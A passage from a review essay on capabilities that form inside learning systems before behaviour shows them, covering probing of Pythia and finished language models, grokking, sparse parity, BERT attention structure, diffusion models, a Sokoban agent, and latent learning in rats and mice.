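| Only the eight | 93.8% |
| All but eight similar random features | 93.1% |

The eight features therefore determine the verb choice when the late readout is applied to the early hidden states, though no model ever ran with this combination.

A related test is closer to what the step-1,000 model was doing. He and colleagues removed the same eight directions from the hidden states and decoded the result with the model's own step-1,000 readout. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 50.0%, although the removed part made up at most 1% of the hidden state's length. The model's choice of verb at step 1,000 evidently depended on something in those directions.

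### Changing how fast the readout learns

If a slow readout causes the gap, speeding it up should close the gap sooner. He and colleagues tested this by training models with 31 million parameters on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's training data. Three of the models started from the same weights and differed only in the learning rate of the readout, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the baseline.

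The median feature reached its greatest length earlier when the readout learned faster, at step 128 in the slowest run, step 64 in the baseline and step 32 in the fastest. In a fourth run, halving the period over which the overall learning rate increased did not change the median.

The gap between availability and expression followed the same order. A probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and He and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of the model's own prediction. These runs did not test subject number. At steps 256 and 512, the gap was largest with the slow readout and smallest with the fast one. It had closed by step 1,024 in the baseline and fast runs, and by step 2,048 in the slow run.

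Swapping readouts between checkpoints also supports the idea that the readout lagged behind in the slow run. That run's step-256 hidden states gave better predictions with the step-512 readout than with their own, by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after alignment. In the fast run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best.

This is the strongest evidence that how fast the readout learns helps determine how long information remains unexpressed, but it is indirect evidence about agreement in Pythia. Changing the readout's learning rate also changes the hidden states, because the error signal that trains the earlier layers passes through the readout. Each condition had one run, and the readout held about 42% of the parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

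The learning rate had a large effect on early performance but little on later performance. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fast run's loss was 1.20 nats below the baseline's, but by the end of training all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other. Someone comparing the models early on could have mistaken a faster readout for a better model.

Choosing between two answers is also a weak test of expression. In the finished Pythia-6.9B, the correct verb scored higher than the incorrect one on 75% of prompts like "The author that admires the senators", but it was never the model's most likely next token. The results therefore show when a distinction appears in the scores, which may be well before the model would write the correct verb.

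### Gaps that remain in finished models

Some gaps between probe accuracy and model accuracy remain at the end of training. On those same prompts, a probe on the finished Pythia-6.9B was 100% accurate, 25 points above the model's own accuracy. The probe was also 100% accurate at identifying the larger of two numbers, while the model managed 63%. The comparison task is a poor example of hidden learning, though, because a probe on the untrained network already scored 86%.

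In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) studied what finished models encode about whether an answer is correct. They trained probes on hidden states at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a reply about the capital of Connecticut. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped most when the model showed no preference for the correct answer, improving accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some of these cases. But when a probe trained on one kind of task was tested on another, it rarely did better than a simple measure based on the model's output scores.

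Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined such hidden knowledge more exactly. For a question *q*, they take every pair of a correct answer *a* and an incorrect answer *b*, and count how often a scoring method *S* ranks the correct one higher:

*K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) / (number of pairs)*.

A model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses its internal states achieves a higher average *K* than any method that uses only its output probabilities.

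One of their questions asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct, which gives eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them got three pairs right. Asking the model whether each answer was true got five right, and using a probe got all eight right. Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's average *K* was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output-based method. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

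Villuri and colleagues doubt that getting such results usually requires looking inside the model. When they had models write conclusions rather than judge them, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. But their shifted-threshold explanation doesn't apply to Gekhman and colleagues' measure, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. Visible features may also matter less when the answers are short names.

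Two later studies found that hidden states did little to help predict errors. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about three percentage points or less over predictions from the prompt. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUC by 0.002 to 0.060. Both studies predicted errors across different questions, whereas Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question, so the later results limit the general claim but do not refute their finding.

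The gap in Pythia differs from these in what the probe reads. Gekhman and colleagues' probe reads a hidden state that the model produces after receiving both the question and a candidate answer. That state can carry information about whether "Volvo Buses" is correct even if that information is absent when the model begins its own answer. In Pythia at step 512, the probe reads the hidden state from which the model predicts its verb, so the information is already available when the model makes that prediction.

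### What the step-512 state represents

Pythia-6.9B's state at step 512 represents the subject's number under Baker and colleagues' loosest standard, representation as information, but the untrained network's states probably did too.

Representation as usable information gives a more specific answer, which the choice of prompts helps to narrow down. In prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", the second noun is always singular, so a probe could succeed even if the state recorded only whether any noun was plural. In the set where the second noun's number varies, the two nouns differ in number in 966 of 2,000 prompts. A probe could reach only about 52% accuracy on this set if the state recorded just the second noun's number. If the state recorded just whether any noun was plural, the probe could reach about 76%, assuming half of the mismatched prompts have singular subjects. The probe reached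 95%, so the state must distinguish the subject from the other noun.

However, the subject is also the first noun in every agreement prompt, so the usable content could be "the first noun is plural" rather than "the subject is plural". Prompts such as "Near the cabinets, the key" would help distinguish the two. Until someone tries them, we can say that the state represents the number of a particular noun, but it is unclear whether it represents that noun as the grammatical subject.

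The evidence does not yet justify attributing either content to the state under the strictest standard, representation as used. A fixed preference for "is" could have hidden an effect on the scores, and comparing the average *m* after plural and singular subjects would reveal such an effect. Intervening on the direction that encodes number could then establish whether that information caused it. The closest existing test removed eight directions from Pythia-1B's hidden states and suggests that by step 1,000 this smaller model was already using information about number to choose its verbs.

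## Capabilities that form before the learning curve shows them

Pythia's published checkpoints are too far apart to show how the model came to use its information about the subject's number. Smaller networks are easier to follow, because researchers can save copies as often as they like and sometimes know exactly which computation the network is learning. In several experiments with these networks, something useful formed inside the network while its test results stayed flat.

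The new structure may already affect outputs while the learning curve is flat. Another process may outweigh its effects, or the test may not require what the structure does.

### Sparse parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on a problem called sparse parity. Each input is a list of *n* numbers, each randomly +1 or −1. A secret set *S* contains *k* of the positions, and the label is the product of the numbers in those positions:

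*y = Π*<sub>i in S</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>.

With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, the label might be *x*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sub>17</sub>*x*<sub>32</sub>. The network has to find the right set among 19,600 possibilities.

The loss stays flat because knowing only some of the positions does not improve accuracy. Someone who has worked out two of them and guesses *x*<sub>4</sub>*x*<sub>17</sub> will be right whenever *x*<sub>32</sub> is +1, which is half the time. Guessing with any other wrong set also gives 50% accuracy, because products over different sets are uncorrelated. In most of the networks that Barak and colleagues tried, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then climbed quickly to 100%.

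The results count against the idea that the networks search at random until they find the answer, although training looks that way. In a million runs, no network succeeded near the start, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately. Runs from the same initial weights took similar lengths of time even when they used different examples. If training were a random search, widening the network should also have helped, as adding searchers would, but beyond a certain width it made little difference.

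Barak and colleagues argue instead that the gradient points faintly towards the right positions from the beginning. Consider a single unit that adds up five inputs with equal weights, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let the label be *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, and let training push up the average product of the label and the output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, one gradient step with learning rate *η* gives

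*Δw*<sub>1</sub> *= Δw*<sub>2</sub> *= +3η/16* and *Δw*<sub>3</sub> *= Δw*<sub>4</sub> *= Δw*<sub>5</sub> *= −η/16*.

The relevant weights grow and the others shrink, even though this unit cannot compute the label by itself. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size between the two kinds of gradient a Fourier gap. The gap narrows quickly as *n* and *k* increase, which helps to explain why learning takes so long.

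They could calculate the whole course of learning for an idealised network that multiplies *k* weighted sums together. Each sum covers its own group of inputs, and each group contains one relevant position. Suppose there are three groups of 101 inputs and every weight starts at 1. If the steps are infinitely small, the irrelevant weights stay at 1, while each relevant weight *v* obeys

*dv/dt = v*<sup>2</sup>, so that *v = 1/(1 − t)*.

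The accuracies below treat the sum of each group's irrelevant inputs as normally distributed:

| Time *t* | Relevant weight *v* | Accuracy of one group's sum at giving its relevant bit | Accuracy on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 58% | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 69% | 52.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 84% | 65.9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 98% | 93.5% |

By *t* = 0.5, the relevant weights have doubled, but label accuracy has risen by only 0.2 points. Getting the label right depends on all three groups, so small improvements in each nearly vanish when multiplied together. Barak and colleagues proved that as the groups get larger, the share of training such a network spends above 49% error approaches 100%.

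The early structure in this network consists of relevant weights that affect every output from the start, but 100 irrelevant inputs outweigh each one. The average product of label and output, which equals *v*<sup>3</sup>, rises from 1 to 8 by *t* = 0.5. The output's average absolute value is about 500, so this shift rarely changes the output's sign.

No such formula exists for ordinary networks. To reveal progress in them, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training:

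*ρ(t) = max*<sub>i</sub> *|w*<sub>i</sub>*(t) − w*<sub>i</sub>*(0)|*.

The quantity *ρ* grew during the plateau and behaved differently when the network was trained on noise. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), which traces the idea of a progress measure to this work, describes such a measure as a smooth function of changing activation values, but *ρ* is a function of the weights. It can show that training is making progress, but not what information any internal state carries. In the idealised network, the table supplies that information, since a probe on one group's sum would identify the relevant bit with increasing accuracy. For an ordinary network, a researcher would have to run the probe at each checkpoint, then reset the growing weights to find out whether they already affect the output.

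The plateau also depends on the architecture. In wide networks whose units raise their input to the power *k*, the error began to fall immediately.

### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training examples and generalising to new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in small transformers that learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 80 + 50 = 17. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

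Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It treats numbers as positions on circles and addition as rotation:

1. The embedding, which turns each number into a vector, represents *a* by cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*) and sin(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w*<sub>k</sub> = 2π*k*/113, and *k* is the frequency, the number of times the position goes round the circle as *a* runs from 0 to 113.
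2. The middle layers combine these values with a trigonometric identity, cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*)cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>*b*) − sin(*w*<sub>k</sub>*a*)sin(*w*<sub>k</sub>*b*), and with the matching one for the sine.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*<sub>k</sub>(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.
4. The network adds up these scores for five "key frequencies", *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

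The network needs several frequencies because one barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the closest wrong answers, which score 0.998. If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

Each of the five frequencies contributes one cosine and one sine direction to the activity of the last middle layer. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely.

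Knowing the algorithm allowed them to look for it at earlier checkpoints. They split the network's output scores into the part that uses the key frequencies and the rest, and defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key-frequency part and a constant remain. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key-frequency part. A network that relies on the circular algorithm should have low restricted loss and high excluded loss, while one that has memorised the training pairs should have the reverse. Training went through three phases:

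| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat and still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, neither training loss nor test loss showed any change. But the excluded loss was rising, which means the network's answers to training pairs increasingly depended on the key frequencies. The general circuit, the part of the network that carries out the circular algorithm, was therefore already affecting outputs thousands of epochs before test loss dropped. On new pairs, the memorising part outweighed it. Suppose that for some new pair, the general circuit favours the right answer by four units while the memorising part favours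 a wrong answer by seven. The network gives the wrong answer. If the memorising part's contribution later shrinks to three units, the network gives the right answer, even if the general circuit has not changed.

The memorising part shrinks because of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero unless they help fit the training examples. Once the general circuit can handle the training pairs, the network can fit them with smaller weights by losing what it memorised. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay and did not happen when there was no regularisation. The delay disappeared when the network had enough training data. How long a capability stays hidden can therefore depend heavily on training settings unrelated to the capability.

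Later work supports the idea of two competing solutions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an account by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever gets results with smaller weights. From this account they predicted two effects that nobody had reported, and experiments confirmed both. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a smaller dataset. In "semi-grokking", the delayed improvement stops well short of perfect test accuracy. The same review reports that researchers can produce or remove grokking by controlling the size of the initial weights, and that grokking also occurs outside algorithmic tasks. According to *Beyond Progress Measures*, some researchers suspected that grokking was specific to transformers until others found it in simpler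 networks.

Restricted and excluded loss are limited because both require the key frequencies of the finished network. The review notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Such measures can have the same hindsight problem as crosscoders, since they would miss a frequency that was important at epoch 3,000 but gone by the end. Excluded loss is less open to this objection than most retrospective measures because it tests what the early network's outputs depended on.

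The fully trained network may contain the best candidate for idle structure in this experiment. Its embedding has six strong frequencies, but later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The sixth is in the same format as the others and carries information about the inputs, but it seems to have almost no effect on the answers.

### Syntactic attention structure

The grokking network had two ways to solve the same problem. In a language model, a new structure may instead help with one kind of prediction before it helps with another.

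Transformers use attention heads to move information between words. For each word, a head weights every other word and draws most of its information from those with the largest weights. Some heads specialise in grammatical relations. If BERT has to predict the missing word "nests" in a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) calls this specialisation syntactic attention structure and follows its development in three BERT training runs.

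They measured the structure by checking how often the best head for each relation linked a word to the word it depends on. To measure grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ on a point of grammar, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score. They dated each change by finding the step *t* at which the curve *f* bends upwards most sharply, the one that maximises

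*[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]*,

where *Δ* is a fixed number of steps.

The loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The score for attention structure rose sharply at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The BLiMP score began to rise sharply afterwards, while the loss was still falling. Both rises were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scores with graded ones.

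The structure was probably already helping BERT predict words before the average BLiMP score reflected it. BERT's loss on missing words began to fall steeply just as the structure formed, and its performance on other language tasks after brief extra training also improved. The average BLiMP score may also hide some early effects. On a few kinds of sentence, accuracy fell when the structure appeared, so the structure may have influenced grammatical choices before it improved them.

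Timing alone cannot establish that grammatical ability depends on the structure, so Chen and colleagues intervened in training. They added a term to the loss:

*L = L*<sub>words</sub> *+ λ Σ γ(x*<sub>i</sub>*, x*<sub>j</sub>*)*.

Here *L*<sub>words</sub> is the usual loss on missing words. The sum covers every pair of grammatically connected words, and *γ* is the largest attention weight between the two. With a positive *λ*, training penalises the heads for attending to grammatical neighbours and suppresses the structure. With a negative *λ*, it promotes the structure. The results were:

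| Treatment of the structure | Loss on missing words, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training removed the sudden rise in grammatical ability and left the model with a clearly lower score. This is stronger evidence than removing heads from a finished network, which might have come to depend on a structure it never needed to learn. Chen and colleagues also point out that a structure may matter early in training and later lose its use, yet remain so entangled with the rest of the finished network that removing it does damage.

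Chen and colleagues use the word "necessary", which is too strong for this result. The suppressed models still scored well above the 50% expected by chance, and Chen and colleagues accept that a model can eventually find other ways to represent some of what the structure provides. Suppression also made the model worse at filling in words and at other language tasks, so the harm was not specific to grammar. Grammatical neighbours are often close together in a sentence, so the penalty may have interfered with attention to nearby words in general. A control could test this by penalising attention to randomly chosen nearby words by the same amount.

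Having more of the structure did not improve grammatical ability, either. Training that promoted it left the BLiMP score about the same and made the loss much worse. Among 25 separately trained BERT models, those with more of the structure were not noticeably better at grammar. A partly formed structure may be enough, since grammatical ability in the promoted runs began to rise sharply before the structure had finished forming.

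The structure also competed with another way of predicting words. When it was suppressed, the loss began an earlier drop at around step 6,000, as the model learned to predict words from the wider context rather than from their grammatical neighbours. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps gave slightly better results at step 100,000, but the advantage was no longer significant by step 300,000. If suppression lasted well beyond step 6,000, the usual surge in the structure never came. An early structure can thus affect what a network learns next, for example by hindering an alternative.

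### Hidden capabilities in concept space

A network may also have an ability that ordinary requests don't bring out. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) looked for such abilities in diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise from random pixels.

The analysis used a concept space, a set of coordinates with one axis for each independent property that varies in the data. For pictures of circles, the axes were colour and size. Each request to the model was a vector specifying both properties. The model trained on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. The test was to draw small blue circles, which were absent from its training data. Separate classifiers judged the colour and size of the circles it drew, so its output at each checkpoint could be plotted as a point in concept space, and its development over training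 as a path.

How quickly the model learns a concept depends on its concept signal, which measures how much the image changes when the concept does:

*σ*<sub>i</sub> *= |∂G(z)/∂z*<sub>i</sub>*|*.

*G* is the process that turns a list of concept values *z* into an image. Colour has a large signal when the red and blue contrast strongly, and size has a small signal when the two sizes are very similar. Park and colleagues varied both signals, and the model learned a concept in fewer steps when its signal was stronger.

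Concept signal also affected the model's early mistakes. When colour had the stronger signal, requests for small blue circles first produced images closer to large blue ones. When size had the stronger signal, the images were closer to small red circles. Park and colleagues call this concept memorisation, because the model treats an unfamiliar request as a familiar one. In concept space, the model's outputs first moved towards one of the training classes and then turned sharply towards small and blue.

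They reproduced the shape of these paths with a simple equation in which the output is always moving towards a target, and the target itself moves:

*d(t) = z̃ + (ẑ − z̃) / (1 + e*<sup>−(t − t̂)</sup>*)*.

The target starts near *z̃*, the memorised class, and moves to *ẑ*, the requested class, around time *t̂*, when the model learns the concept. The equation describes this turn but doesn't explain it, because the researchers put *t̂* into it.

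Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already combine the two concepts at the turn, although it was not yet producing correct images. They tested this in two ways. In the first test, they changed the network's internal encoding *h* of the request:

*h′ = h + α h*<sub>blue</sub> *− β h*<sub>large</sub>.

This adds to the component for blue and reduces the one for large. In the other test, "overprompting", they left the network unchanged and prompted it for a much stronger blue than any it had trained on.

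With ordinary requests, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 steps, while others never succeeded. With either intervention, all five runs could draw small blue circles from about step 6,000, when the path turned. Neither intervention worked before then, which shows that the interventions do not simply create the ability themselves. Something must have changed inside the network around step 6,000.

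Part of the remaining delay seems to come from how the network encodes requests. Park and colleagues took the component that encodes them from the end of training and inserted it at earlier checkpoints. In some runs, but not in others, the network then produced the right images from around step 6,000. In those runs, the image generator could already produce the images, but the original encoding of requests was slow to drive it. The readout swap in Pythia is a similar test at the opposite end of the network, where the readout may have been slow to use the hidden states.

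The early ability was therefore already in use, and is best described as one that ordinary requests activated too weakly. Park and colleagues plotted the sudden turn from the model's responses to ordinary requests, so those requests did activate it to some extent. Behaviour had already changed by step 6,000 when colour and size are measured separately, and the delay appears only when the score requires both to be right. The interventions also pushed the network outside its normal range, so their success doesn't show whether the ordinary encoding of "blue" was already sufficient.

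The gap between forming a capability and showing it on request can last throughout training. Park and colleagues trained a model on celebrity photographs of men with and without hats and women without hats. In 2 million steps, it never learned to draw women with hats on request, but changing its internal encoding could make it do so from about step 500,000. In another experiment with coloured shapes, they hid the colour word in half of the requests for red triangles. Overprompting then produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps.

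Park and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking. In grokking, the general circuit grows gradually. They found that the ability to combine concepts appeared suddenly, even when they intervened on the internal encoding. Their test also differs because it requires a combination that never appears in training. They acknowledge their concepts are simple and most of their data are artificial.

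Fully trained language models offer a partial parallel. *Latent Introspection* (2026) examines whether models can report that someone has injected a concept into their internal activity. Signs of detection appeared in intermediate layers and in the probabilities of possible answers, even when the models' answers did not reveal it. The paper suggests that other capabilities might be hidden in the same way, but does not claim that this is likely or common. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. The study did not follow models through training, so it does not show that a hidden ability comes before a visible one.

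### A planning agent with no clear lag

Internal structure doesn't always develop before behaviour changes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each 8-by-8 board had four boxes, and a careless push could make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do.

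They looked for two concepts useful for planning: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a given square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Each layer of the network keeps 32 numbers for each square, and linear probes on these numbers predicted both concepts far better than probes on the board itself. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

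In the finished agent these states were in use. Bush and colleagues took the vector *w*<sub>k</sub> that a probe had learned for value *k* and added it to the state *g* of a chosen square:

*g′ = g + w*<sub>k</sub>.

They did this on boards where the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes, marking squares on the short route as "never" and pointing the agent towards the long one. The agent then solved the puzzle by taking the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. With vectors from untrained probes, it did so in about 30%. Redirecting a box instead of the agent worked 56% to 81% of the time.

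To see when planning developed, they saved the agent every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint, they fitted new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles the agent could solve only if it first stood still for five steps. Standing still gives the network 15 extra rounds of computation. An agent that plans could use them to improve its plan, but one that merely reacts to the board should gain little from them.

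Thinking time helped the agent at the checkpoints where its planning concepts were well formed, and the concepts and the benefit developed together early in training. Bush and colleagues also measured how much the decoded plan improved over the 15 rounds, and this improvement appeared at about the same time as the benefit in solved puzzles. Unlike the grokking network, the agent showed no long period in which its internal structure developed but its behaviour did not improve.

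This result is a correlation across checkpoints, so it could miss a lag of less than a million moves that fell between two of them. Benefiting from extra time is also only one effect of planning, and the agent may have used the same concepts earlier in ordinary play. Bush and colleagues intervened only on the finished agent, so they did not test when the states began to affect its moves. Repeating the intervention at the early checkpoints would test this.

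The labelling also makes a lag harder to find. Each square is labelled with what the agent actually goes on to do there, so the probes learn to predict behaviour. If an early agent had worked out a good route and then failed to follow it, the labels would have described the moves it made instead, and the probes would not have been trained to detect the abandoned plan. To look for such a plan, a researcher could label the squares with the best available solution and check whether that solution becomes decodable before the agent begins to follow it.

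## Neural activity that runs ahead of behaviour in animals and people

Researchers cannot save a copy of a mouse's brain during training and return to it later, so they see each stage of learning only once. They record from a small part of the brain, and often have to silence a whole region when they would rather change a single pattern of activity. Behaviour is also hard to score, because an animal may know which action is correct and still have a reason to do something else. Psychologists faced this last problem long before anyone could record from hundreds of neurons, and they dealt with it by changing the test conditions.

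### Latent learning in rats

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put hungry rats through a maze with many dead ends, once a day for more than two weeks. One group found food at the end every day, and these rats entered fewer dead ends over time. Another group never found food there and improved only slightly. A third group found no food for the first ten days and did about as badly as the second group. These rats found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth their errors dropped to roughly the level of the rats that had found food all along.

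The regularly fed rats needed many rewarded runs to perform this well, but the late-fed rats matched them after one. The late-fed rats must therefore have learned most of the route during the ten days when their error scores hardly showed it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

What the rats had learned may still have affected their behaviour before the food arrived. A rat with no reason to hurry might enter a dead end to explore it, and this would count as an error even if the rat knew the way. The experiment also doesn't show what form this learning took. Tolman favoured a "cognitive map", but nobody recorded from the rats' brains, and a well-practised sequence of turns might have produced the same drop in errors.

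### Knowledge that rewarded trials hide

Tolman and Honzik revealed hidden learning by adding a reward. Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019), in *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, did it by taking one away. Their mice heard one of two tones. Licking a tube after the target tone produced water, while licking after the other tone, the foil, produced nothing. During training sessions the researchers removed the tube for 20 to 40 "probe trials" and recorded whether the mice still made licking movements. After 1,500 to 2,000 trials of training, the averages for 14 mice were:

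| Kind of trial | Licked after the target | Licked after the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Tube present | 96% | 82% |
| Tube absent | 93% | 19% |

The mice hardly seemed to know the difference between the tones when the tube was present, but they performed like experts when it was removed and made errors again when it was returned. In seven mice that the researchers followed throughout training, performance reached expert level after about 1,800 trials on the probe test and about 4,700 on the ordinary one. The mice also varied much less from one another on the probe test, with a standard deviation of 358 trials instead of 2,047. Most of the apparent difference between fast and slow learners was therefore in how soon they showed what they knew.

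In another version, mice pressed a lever to earn water, and the tube appeared only briefly to deliver it. This made it less likely that they responded to the foil simply because they could not resist the tube. Removing the reward still cut responses to the foil from 80% to 38%. Two ferrets showed a similar effect, as did rats that had to learn when food would arrive in a cup, although the cup was always there.

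Kuchibhotla and colleagues explain the results with a model in which reward changes what an animal has learned, while the presence or absence of reward changes only how the brain reads it out. Each tone excites a decision unit by an amount *E* and inhibits it by an amount *I*, and the animal tends to lick when

*E − cI*

is high. The factor *c* depends on the context. To take invented numbers, let *E* be 5 and *I* be 1 for the target, and let *E* be 4 and *I* be 5 for the foil. With *c* = 1, the target scores 4 and the foil −1, so the animal licks only for the target. If the prospect of water halves the inhibition, the scores are 4.5 and 1.5, and the animal licks for both. Its stored associations are the same in the two cases.

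A simpler possibility is that animals are more willing to act when a reward is available. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* (2022) found that people also discriminated better in blocks without reinforcement, and attributed the improvement to a weaker general tendency to act rather than to the unmasking of learnt associations.

The usual measure of discrimination does not settle whether the tube merely makes the mouse more willing to lick. It is *d′ = z(H) − z(F)*, where *H* and *F* are the rates of responding to the target and the foil, and *z* converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A greater willingness to lick should raise *z(H)* and *z(F)* equally and leave *d′* unchanged. For the averages above, *d′* is about 2.4 without the tube and 0.8 with it, but a change in willingness could still produce this drop if the mouse also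 missed some trials for unrelated reasons, such as grooming. Suppose that the tube lowers the mouse's threshold for licking by 1.95 standard deviations and that the mouse misses 4% of trials for such reasons. It would then lick after 96% of targets and 82% of foils, exactly as observed, because responses to the target were already too close to their ceiling to rise. Kuchibhotla and colleagues tested a shift in threshold, and it fitted the full learning curves less well than a change in inhibition did, which is better evidence than the averages.

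On either explanation, the knowledge was probably already affecting ordinary trials, since the mice licked significantly more often after the target than after the foil even with the tube present. Another process outweighed the effect of what they knew, much as the memorising part of the grokking network outweighed the general circuit. The extra licks may have been useful, because licking after every tone earned the most water early in training. Johns Hopkins University (2025), describing later work on the same task, suggests that animals that appear to make mistakes are sometimes testing the limits of what they know.

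### Recording and silencing during learning

Drieu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid emergence of latent knowledge in the sensory cortex drives learning*, found that a decoder could tell the two tones apart from activity in the mouse auditory cortex on the first day of training, and that it did no better on later days. But Kuchibhotla and colleagues had found that mice barely discriminated between the tones on the probe test in the first 500 trials. The auditory cortex therefore carried information about which tone was played before the mice knew what the tones meant, and the mice knew what they meant before they reliably acted on that knowledge.

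Drieu and colleagues then asked whether auditory cortex contributed to the learning. In eight mice, they used light to silence it on 90% of rewarded trials, leaving it active on the other 10% and on every probe trial. Eight control mice received the same light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to it. The silenced mice performed worse than the controls even on trials when the cortex was active. If silencing had only disrupted choices in the moment, it would not have affected those trials, so it had impaired what the mice learned.

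The effect of silencing auditory cortex on current performance changed during training. At first silencing made little difference, because the mice did badly with or without it. Later it made them clearly worse, and once they had mastered the task it again made little difference. Four other mice, which first received the silencing as experts, were not impaired. Testing only on the first or last day would have suggested that the mice did not use auditory cortex for this task.

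But silencing a region removes all of its signals, so this experiment does not show that learning relied on the cortex's information about the tones. Learning more plausibly relied on a signal that predicted reward. This signal appeared within tens of trials, occurred after mistaken licks only early in training, and faded in experts. Silencing the cortex only during the period when this signal normally occurred also impaired rapid learning. The mice may have identified the tones using other parts of the auditory system, rather than the activity that Drieu and colleagues could decode on the first day.

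Sensory information in the brain can change while an animal learns to use it. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* reports that, in mouse touch cortex, information about an object's location grew from the start of training. Information about the animal's choice appeared mostly in the later stages, and the readout of sensory information became more efficient. Learning may also spread sensory information to more brain areas. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* compared trained mice with six mice that had seen the same visual stimuli but received rewards at random. Neurons in the visual system followed changes in the stimulus in both groups, but such responses were prominent in frontal and motor cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum only in the trained mice. Because the study compared different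 animals, it shows where learning made a difference but not whether the change came before the behaviour.

### Exposure without a task

Neural changes during training may come from seeing the stimuli rather than from learning the task. *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing some mice the same images without the task. The mice ran through virtual corridors with photographs of natural textures on the walls, such as leaves in one corridor and circles in another. One group received water in only one of the corridors and learned within about two weeks to lick there in anticipation. Another group ran through the same corridors for a similar time without water. A control group saw corridors with striped gratings instead.

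The researchers recorded from between 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at once and scored how well each distinguished the corridors:

*selectivity = (μ*<sub>1</sub> *− μ*<sub>2</sub>*) / ((σ*<sub>1</sub> *+ σ*<sub>2</sub>*) / 2)*,

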